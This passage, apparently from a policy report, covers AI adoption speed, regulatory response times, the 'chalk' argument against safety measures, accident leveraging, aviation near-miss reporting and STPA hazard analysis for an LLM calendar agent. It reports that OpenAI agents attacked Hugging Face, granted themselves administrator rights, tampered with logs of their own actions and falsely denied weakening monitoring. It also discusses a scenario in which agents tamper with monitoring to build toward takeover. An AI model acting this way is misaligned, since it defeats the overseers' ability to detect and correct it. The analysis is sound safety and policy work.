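The last term is the later benefit if AI turns out to be safe. With B = 1, D = 4 and δ = 0.9, trying AI is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful is below 39 per cent. If people could learn nothing from the trial, the limit would be 25 per cent, so the chance to learn justifies some extra risk.

The argument is weaker if adopters cannot withdraw AI, because full use would still reveal the harm but nobody could act on the discovery. Gans compares how each kind of learning should change adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning more.

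| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists need not change |

Gans makes a good case for faster adoption when the harms are ordinary, such as a chatbot that demotivates schoolchildren. A laboratory would probably miss that harm, and a school could stop using the chatbot. The argument doesn't work for a decisive failure, because there would be no later chance to use the lesson.

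The July attack does not fit neatly into either row, because it happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, yet it harmed another company. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a limited trial, and then use the results to release or withdraw it. The paper shows that this works better than a tax, because the regulator cannot see how risky the developer believes the system to be. But the policy depends on trials staying limited, and OpenAI's test did not stay limited.

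In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. The company cannot undo what it has scaled up. It gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and moves the cap as new evidence arrives. A company with private reasons for caution can go more slowly than the limit allows.

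They also find that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, which is useful if people doubt that a government will keep its promises. The same kind of limit is also best in a version of the model where the technology becomes safer with time, for instance as legislators write rules. But the regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has grown and enforce the limit. For AI, it would have to know about models that companies use only internally.

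### How long the window may be

Acemoglu and Lensman's forty years and OpenAI's 78 days reflect very different views of AI. *Why They Disagree* compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is optimistic about AI, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is not. They agree about what AI can do now, and neither would accept human extinction, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. In this report's terms, these are disagreements about W and about how s compares with d.

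The best-known case for a long window is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI methods, such as language models, can improve quickly, but that "speed limits" apply to building products with those methods and to people's use of the products. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric power, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a real road can kill someone.

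The limits are strictest where mistakes do the most harm. Hospitals adopted a program from Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such problems, and the regulation they lead to, will keep adoption slow in medicine and similar fields. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

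If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow institutions are less of a problem than they seem. The hospitals, companies and agencies that take years to write new rules also take years to adopt AI, so W and L would lengthen together. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The markets survived, and regulators responded with new safeguards such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

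This reasoning depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so that faster progress in methods does not by itself make AI more dangerous. The July attack is evidence against that view, because the main model was a research prototype with no customers. They could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed it by giving it tools and a route to the outside world. They also recommend ordinary precautions that OpenAI had neglected, such as giving a program only the access it needs. But the model could attack Hugging Face without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it or a slow customer to adopt it.

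The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already criticised the essay on this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and cautious ones matter much less. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours.

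A stronger part of the reply is that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and want it to speed up their own research. The group expected AI to start improving itself in earnest within two to ten years of 2025. It also doubts that self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit on how fast AI can develop, since a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the cars took two decades because their software learned inefficiently, and that software can improve. The group agrees that AI research will become automated gradually, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerous, as skiing down Mount Everest would be.

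Ajeya Cotra described the speed-limit argument to Narayanan in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* In her account, developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may refuse to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Neither limit applies much to writing software or attacking a computer network, where an AI can try something, see the result and try again within seconds.

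Hendrik Luuk's simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* show how much this difference could matter. A simulated agent makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but each test takes the same time for every agent. If one agent picks the most promising hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and another does so 10 per cent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random, the first can never be more than nine times as fast. Even an agent that always chose well needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. These numbers follow largely from Luuk's assumptions, but they are a reason to ask of any forecast of a fast takeoff how many of the necessary steps have to wait for the physical world.

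Improving AI software may require few such steps. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considers what would happen if AI took over that work completely. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress in one year. Much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on whether researchers run short of computing power for experiments. If the risk had been doubling every year, three years of progress in one would multiply it by eight, close to the tenfold growth in the table above.

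Measurements from late 2026 show fast progress, but they cannot show whether such an explosion has begun. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, combines many tests into a single index. In September, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend.

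Hacking results are easier to compare with the time between an incident and the reform that follows it. In April, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access, but a predecessor had never succeeded. The two results came about eight months apart. If work on a law had started in April and moved as fast as the one passed after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the law would still have been about nine months from being signed.

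Cotra's forecast is the most alarming of the recent ones. In a passage quoted by Platformer, she calls the July attack more than halfway to a full AI takeover and then mentions a period of six months, which some readers took as her forecast for a takeover. She expanded the passage on 30 August and later clarified that the six months referred only to the first step, when agents would become able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. She gave no date for the later steps towards a takeover.

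The forecast can therefore be checked early in 2027, but it gives little indication of when control might finally be lost. It does suggest how the chance to correct the problem could pass unnoticed. If the hidden agents tampered with the company's monitoring, people might go on investigating other incidents for years after they had lost the ability to correct the one that mattered. Cotra was extrapolating from a single attack, and agents might not attempt what they are able to do. But a government that waited to see whether she was right would have used up the first six months.

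### Shortening the loop

AI companies could make their own loops much shorter, because detection took up nearly all of OpenAI's 78 days. After the attack, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) a change to its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Good monitors and a rule that suspicious work stops by default could shorten a loop from weeks to hours.

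AI would help legislators much less. In the 2.7-year example, detection and investigation together take 110 days, or about 11 per cent of the total. Even if AI made both instant, the law would still take about 2.4 years. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but Congress already had several drafts in July and still disagreed about whether to override state laws and how much to fear China.

Governments can save more time by deciding in advance who may act. The Commerce Department needed no new law in June when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Under an adaptive speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, legislators would have to agree only once, and an agency could then lower the limit after an incident without asking them again. But the agency could make mistakes that a slower process might have caught, or give way to the companies it regulates.

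Using AI to speed up reform has another drawback, because the same models also speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with very capable systems to use them to influence officials and cut red tape. That would shorten a government's response time, but it might also remove the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to leave time for reform.

### Lengthening the window

The other possibility is to slow AI down. Suppose a slowdown made risk take two years to grow tenfold instead of one. The chance of a decisive failure before a law that takes 2.7 years to finish came into effect would fall from 89 to about 17 per cent. This is a slightly larger reduction than finishing the law a year sooner would bring.

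However, a slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to finish reforms or safety research that they could not have finished otherwise. In this model, AI would still reach the same level of danger eventually, but it would spend twice as long at each level on the way. Without better safeguards, the total risk by the time it got there would be higher than with no slowdown.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes a view from 2023 that people should save a pause until AI is nearly at the dangerous level and good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months might achieve a lot. In the tenfold example, though, the rate of decisive failures after two years is 1 a year. If companies then stopped building stronger models for six months but kept using the ones they had, the chance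 of a decisive failure during the pause would be 39 per cent. The same pause at the start would carry a chance of 0.5 per cent, but the AI of that time would be less useful for research. A late pause would therefore have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the development of new ones. People would also have to trust research help from models they had just judged too dangerous to improve.

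Slowing down has become a more respectable idea since the attack. Sam Altman told journalists at the Capitol that he would not use the word "deceleration" but that AI companies had talked about the need to "pace" development as models become more capable, according to reporters' notes collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. He called an employee petition on the subject very important and said he was open to compulsory testing before release. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two proposals that use the same word: the AI Futures Project's "How to Pace the US Frontier" (5 August) and Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September). Agreeing on the word still leaves open how fast the pace should be, who sets it, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

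Approval requirements would slow AI down even without a general limit on it. In Luuk's simulations, some discoveries required an institution's permission before an agent could continue. In the software setting, this cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The smarter agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time. Such checks work only on agents that cannot get around them, and in June OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator rights over the software store.

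A slowdown also takes time to arrange, because somebody has to negotiate it, write it down and check that the others comply. A single company can pause in a day but may lose customers to its rivals. A national law would face the same delays as the bills now in Congress. After Chernobyl, governments needed five months to agree on treaties about warning and assistance, and eight years to adopt one on reactor safety. An agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI would be closer to the reactor safety treaty. If the two governments start negotiating only after a failure frightens them, the negotiations will use up some of the time before takeoff that a slowdown is meant to extend.

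## The argument that preventing small failures makes the first large one worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that some safety measures do harm because they work. A measure that prevents small failures lets developers carry on, so the first large failure involves a more powerful system. They agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and they offer the argument as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion few people want to accept.

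### The doomed rock climber

A woman is starting a climb that you are certain she cannot finish. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher could kill her, so you should refuse.

The version for AI has four premises:

1. AI will fail at some point.
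2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not take safety measures. The second premise is about averages. A climber who falls from high up could land on pillows, and one who falls from lower down could land on spikes, but we should still expect the higher fall to be worse.

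The argument applies only to precautions that help developers build stronger AI. Sterri and Skjelbred mention a likely example in *Automation and Its Discontents*. Training models on people's ratings of their answers is a safety technique, but it has arguably also been crucial in making the models useful enough to sell. Sterilising surgical instruments, by contrast, does not make them more dangerous later.

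Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They call the choice of definition delicate but think the argument would work with various others. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was not a failure, and OpenAI's repairs afterwards might count as chalk. The argument implies that if people learned from a hundred harmless incidents and so postponed the first disaster, they would make that disaster worse. It therefore counts against learning from small incidents as well as preventing them.

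The argument also assumes that the potential damage keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful. Once a climber is high enough that a fall would certainly kill them, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. The three philosophers doubt that the damage from AI has such a limit, since AI could enslave or torture people as well as kill them. But if the worst outcome is extinction, then once AI is powerful enough to cause it, a measure that postpones the failure gives people more years of life without making the failure worse.

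### Optimism and mitigation

An optimist rejects the first premise and hopes that safety measures will prevent failure altogether. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a rarer disaster comes later and, on the second premise, does more damage. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. *AI Safety* gives three reasons to doubt that it will:

- Every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch.
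- Near-perfect safety becomes harder with each improvement, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the board, while causing damage requires no such precision.
- Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough.

Whether failure is close to certain depends on how the yearly risk changes. If human error keeps it at 0.1 per cent, the chance of a failure within a thousand years is about 63 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of a failure stays below 2 per cent, however many years pass. The first reason suggests that risk has a floor but does not establish how low it is. Air travel has become far safer even though it also depends on fallible people, but aircraft have not become more dangerous in the way that AI might.

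Mitigation means expecting AI to fail and trying to limit the damage. The three philosophers don't dispute that this can work in ordinary cases, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They doubt that mitigation could stop a final catastrophe, partly because undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond would take far more precision than throwing it.

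They add that mitigation can change when failures happen, which may increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the AI's power. A failure that is certain to happen at power 5 does 25 units of damage. If a measure makes the failure equally likely to happen at power 1 or power 9, the average power is still 5, but the expected damage rises to (1 + 81)/2 = 41.

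They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. They accept that adding handles "could be a great idea", even though she would climb higher. Many AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. OpenAI's new rule that staff pause suspicious work by default could stop some failures before they start and cut others short. The argument is most persuasive against measures that make AI misbehave less often but do nothing to limit the harm when it does.

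### Whether failures teach

The remaining reply, which the paper calls holism, is that focusing on the first failure is a mistake. According to one version, AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe. The three philosophers consider this a gamble, since an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

In another version, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The overall outcome can therefore be better even when the first disaster is worse. The three philosophers reply that, with AI, nobody can be certain that the later disasters would happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also attract investment, which would bring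 the final catastrophe sooner.

The point about the town depends on people learning from the loss of the village, and the case for refusing the climber chalk has a similar weakness. A fall from four feet is the lesser evil only if she then stays on the ground or climbs differently. If she tries again with someone else's chalk, she breaks bones in the early fall and still dies in a later one. Anyone who prefers AI to fail early assumes, like the supporters of sociotechnical safety, that a failure will change what people do next.

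Yet *AI Safety* treats learning as an objection to its argument. The objection is that people learn more from a larger first failure. A climber may learn little from a small tumble, but a broken ankle would make her rethink her approach. Giving her chalk might then be worthwhile, because it leads to a fall she will learn from. NASA, for example, investigated falling foam thoroughly only after it lost Columbia.

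The paper's main answer is that the reasoning about one climb applies to every climb, so if chalk makes each climb end worse, a series of climbs with chalk must be worse than a series without it. But that holds only if one climb has no effect on the next, and anyone who thinks climbers learn from earlier climbs denies this.

Suppose a mild first failure causes 1 unit of harm and leaves a 20 per cent chance of a decisive failure that causes 100. The total expected harm is 21 units. If the first failure is severe, it causes 10 units but frightens people into reforms that reduce the chance of the decisive failure to 5 per cent, so the total expected harm falls to 15 units even though the first failure was worse.

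However, this assumes that people survive the severe failure and can still make reforms. If the severe failure had more than about a 7 per cent chance of being decisive itself, the mild failure would again be better. Learning therefore leaves a gap in the argument, but it justifies accepting a larger first failure only if people are very likely to survive that failure with the power to reform.

The three philosophers also expect learning to be too slow, because it depends on the same fallible people and organisations as any other safety measure, and because each new incident brings another chance of catastrophe. The delays at OpenAI and in Congress support the first reason.

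In a footnote, they consider the more extreme hope that the larger failure would end all climbing for good, while a smaller one would be too mild to do so. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

### What an early failure has to achieve

If an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a decisive failure does 100, the early failure reduces total expected harm only if it lowers the chance of a decisive one by more than one percentage point. In symbols, 100(p − r) must be greater than 1, where p is the chance of a decisive failure if the early one does not happen and r is the chance if it does. An early failure that teaches nothing leaves that chance unchanged and only adds harm.

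How far the chance falls depends on whether people notice and explain the failure, whether the lesson holds for stronger systems, whether companies or governments change their rules, and whether the change comes in time. Suppose the chance of a decisive failure starts at 10 per cent and a completed reform would halve it. If each of these four conditions has the same chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the results are:

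| Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all four | Fall in the chance of a decisive failure | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.3 points | No |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 points | Yes |
| 90% | 66% | 3.3 points | Yes |

The early failure does as much good as harm when each condition has about a 67 per cent chance of being met. One unlikely condition can be enough to make it do more harm than good. If the first three conditions have a 90 per cent chance each but the change has only a 20 per cent chance of coming in time, the chance of a decisive failure falls by 0.7 points, which is too little to offset the harm. A fast takeoff therefore makes early failures less valuable as well as harder to recover from. And if people draw the wrong lesson, as Soares and Yudkowsky fear in *Will there be warning shots?*, an early failure could raise the chance of a decisive one.

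The answer also depends heavily on the harms being compared. An accident that killed 10,000 people would cause one 800,000th as many deaths as an extinction that killed 8 billion, counting only people now alive. It would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by just over 0.0001 of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate an accident's effect that precisely, or even be sure that it would lower the chance at all. Someone who relied on such calculations could defend almost any disaster short of extinction.

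### Accidents as a route to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne return to the hope of ending the climb. They describe four ways humanity might survive for the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. People might ban the research. Powerful AI might have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that had such a goal.

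They regard accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban. An accident could convince governments that AI is dangerous and give them an obvious thing to prohibit, such as the ability that caused it. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. To lead to a ban, an accident must also be clearly caused by an AI and must not look preventable by a small change to the system. Critics said ordinary engineering would have prevented the July attack.

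Cappelen and colleagues mention the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships, and the effect of nuclear accidents on reactor building. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes, so the Hindenburg is a weak precedent for banning a technology with no substitute. They also give counterexamples. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but nobody has banned cars or polluting devices in general. No ban or restriction that followed an accident has lasted for the thousands of years they have in mind.

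If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing them can also prevent the ban. In the paper's main example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI from improving. By 2040 developers have built a system that can get past the old safeguard, and it destroys humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that any accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing a particular accident certainly avoids its direct harm and might hardly affect the chance of a ban. They add that supporters of this approach may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring a licence before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents.

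The value of a ban depends on how likely the other routes to survival are to succeed. The paper multiplies the chances that each of the four routes fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table below shows how much an accident would have to raise the chance of a ban, using some of the paper's sample figures and the earlier costs of 1 and 100.

| Outlook | Chance of humanity's destruction | Chance that the three routes other than a ban all fail | Rise in the chance of a ban needed to repay the accident |
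|---|---|---|---|
| Each route has a 10% chance of success | 65.6% | 72.9% | 1.4 points |
| Most hope rests on AI having harmless goals | 21.6% | 27% | 3.7 points |
| Each route has a 50% chance | 6.25% | 12.5% | 8 points |
| Each route has a 90% chance | 0.01% | 0.1% | No rise would be enough |

People who are optimistic about the other routes therefore have less reason to see any good in an accident. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper has not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the danger, because there may be ways to survive that they have not listed, but they doubt that it exaggerates the danger by much.

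### Expecting, preparing and allowing

Someone can expect accidents, prepare to use them, or allow them to happen. People debating accident leveraging tend not to distinguish these positions, although each faces different objections.

Expecting accidents is a forecast and should be judged mainly on whether it is correct. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that an accident of the right size will come in time, partly because a deceptive AI might wait to act until it could win.

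Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, adds that some dangers build up without causing an accident along the way. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. While the system remained robust, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules. AI could weaken connected institutions in the same way.

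Some people not only expect accidents but hope for them. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) reports that people on her own side often tell her they must hope for warning shots. She refuses because she is trying to prevent disasters.

Preparing to use an accident need not make one more likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that people who decide beforehand how to respond to an accident can guard against panic and self-interest when one happens. Cappelen and colleagues say this kind of preparation is what they mean by leveraging. They want to put more effort into turning an accident into effective policy, and nothing in their proposal supports causing one. Preparation also complements prevention. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they use it to argue for safety.

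Allowing accidents is much harder to defend. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who wants a ban, knows that no party has the political strength to pass one, and interprets the safety rules loosely in the hope of an accident. This regulator would use the victims as a mere means to benefit others.

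The doctrine of double effect treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen, so it might clear a regulator of that charge if they chose the same loose rules to promote economic growth. But then nobody would be aiming for an accident large enough to prompt a ban and small enough to survive, and humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that in a broad sense everyone allows accidents, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them. They suggest that in the sense that matters morally, someone typically allows an accident when others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues hold that leveraging does not support allowing accidents in this sense, even if it makes accidents more likely.

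That defence works for a campaigner who drafts a ban instead of improving a model's safeguards, but not for an engineer who withholds technology that could save the city in 2030. Vredenburgh's regulator is a closer case, because preventing accidents is the regulator's job, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. The suggested preference for liability over licensing raises the same problem. Lawmakers could reasonably choose liability because it makes companies more careful, but choosing it because it prevents fewer accidents would mean accepting deaths as a route to a ban.

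Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger over lost jobs to build support for a ban. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and trade unions already know how to organise. They think this is less objectionable than using accidents, because society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. But they suggest supporters of a ban might have to back faster automation in the short run, so that workers feel the harm and mobilise.

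Cappelen and colleagues doubt that labour unrest would lead to a lasting ban on AI. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and the paper's authors know of no good example of worries about labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also do little to change policy in another. The more an economy depends on AI, the harder it becomes to remove.

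The plan might also need some people to speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan could defeat itself if the public found out. A plan to allow fatal accidents would be even harder to admit to. *Warning shots a theory* asks readers to imagine telling the public that safety advocates knew of the danger but let people die because they thought everyone else was too stupid to understand it any other way.

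## Learning without waiting for a disaster

People who refuse to wait for an accident, or expect the first serious one to come too late, need other ways to find out what can go wrong. Safety engineers already collect reports of small errors, analyse designs before anyone uses them, stage failures and rehearse emergencies. Some countries also keep permanent teams of investigators. The better these methods work for AI, and the fewer real failures they require, the more of sociotechnical safety would still be usable if incidents were scarce.

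### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that an incident at United Airlines in October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only within the company.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Six months later it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, and suggested NASA. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

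Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can send in a report. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and cannot use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

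- they broke the rule by mistake
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years
- they sent NASA a report within ten days

Accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender for details. NASA then sends back the part of the form that identifies the sender, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to remove it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA has no power to order such changes. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for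 every 278 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert contribute to research, and many go into a public database.

### Designing a similar system for AI

Wei and Heim break the design of any reporting system into seven choices. The right-hand column shows how aviation's voluntary system makes them.

| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
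| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders, to a company, a public agency or another body | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | From a hidden flaw to a near miss or actual harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA then removes the name |
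| What follows | Sharing information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | Alerts, research and a public database |

The nine industries they examined suggest that one system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not report their own mistakes. A government that wants both may need two systems. It may also need to take reports from several groups, because no single group sees all the harm. American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others. Evidence of the 2026 AI failures was similarly scattered across a teacher's wiki, a police website and the developers' records.

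Compulsory reporting needs precise rules. Some American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, so companies kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could send a short first report soon after a severe incident and add their findings later. Companies that expect lawsuits may deliberately write less down, so a law that makes AI developers liable for their agents could leave investigators with poorer records unless it also requires record-keeping.

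Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. But aviation's success with reporting them has been hard to copy. When NASA began running a similar system for American railways, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better, because AI companies compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details and have almost no trade unions to help run such a scheme.

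Another problem with AI is that the closest witness to a near miss is often the agent that caused it. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows it and has a reason to report it, but agents at OpenAI tampered with the records of their own actions, and one falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. A reporting system for AI would therefore depend on people who notice what the agents do, such as the team that saw the message board in May 2026. With a confidential channel to an outside agency, that team might have been able to bypass colleagues who did not grasp the importance of what it saw, but the channel would not have helped with the escapes that no employee detected.

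### Looking for hazards before anything fails

The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs shook as they unfolded. Sensors registered the shaking as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software worked as designed, but nobody had told the programmers to expect false signals. An engineer who combined estimates of how likely each part was to break would have missed the danger. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give this as one of several accidents that happened without any part breaking.

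Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such dangers in advance. It has four steps, which Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out in a diagram:

1. Define the purpose. The analysts list the *losses* that people refuse to accept, such as deaths, and the *hazards* that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst conditions. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
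2. Model the control structure. The analysts draw who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might fail.

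In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) identifies the lander's unsafe action as switching off the thrusters in the air, and the scenario behind it as the false touchdown signal. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, but the lander shows what the older methods tend to leave out.

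### An agent with a calendar and an email account

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a person's calendar. The agent can list and change events and send emails. In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague concerned, revealing the reason.

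In the first step, the analysts ask what each person values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt news, so a delay is also a loss. In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to the calendar and the email service and receives their replies.

For the third step, Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four kinds of control error from Leveson's work. Applied to the email command, they suggest these dangers:

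| Control error | What the calendar agent might do |
|---|---|
| Gives an unsafe command | Emails a colleague about the medical appointment |
| Fails to give a necessary command | Moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Gives a command at the wrong time | Tells people after the meeting was due to start |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | Tells three of the ten people invited, then stops |

The fourth step is to ask why the agent would reveal the appointment. To find a free slot, it has to read the whole calendar, so it has already seen the private title when it writes the email. Nothing marks the title as private, and explaining a change of plan is usually polite. A better model would make this mistake less often, but might still make it.

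Doshi and colleagues therefore put the safeguard outside the model. They turn the goal of protecting privacy into a rule that a program can enforce. Details of an event are private from anyone not invited to it, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. A second rule requires the agent to email everyone invited to an event immediately after changing it. A separate program checks each command before it takes effect and can block it, allow it, ask the user or require a missing step.

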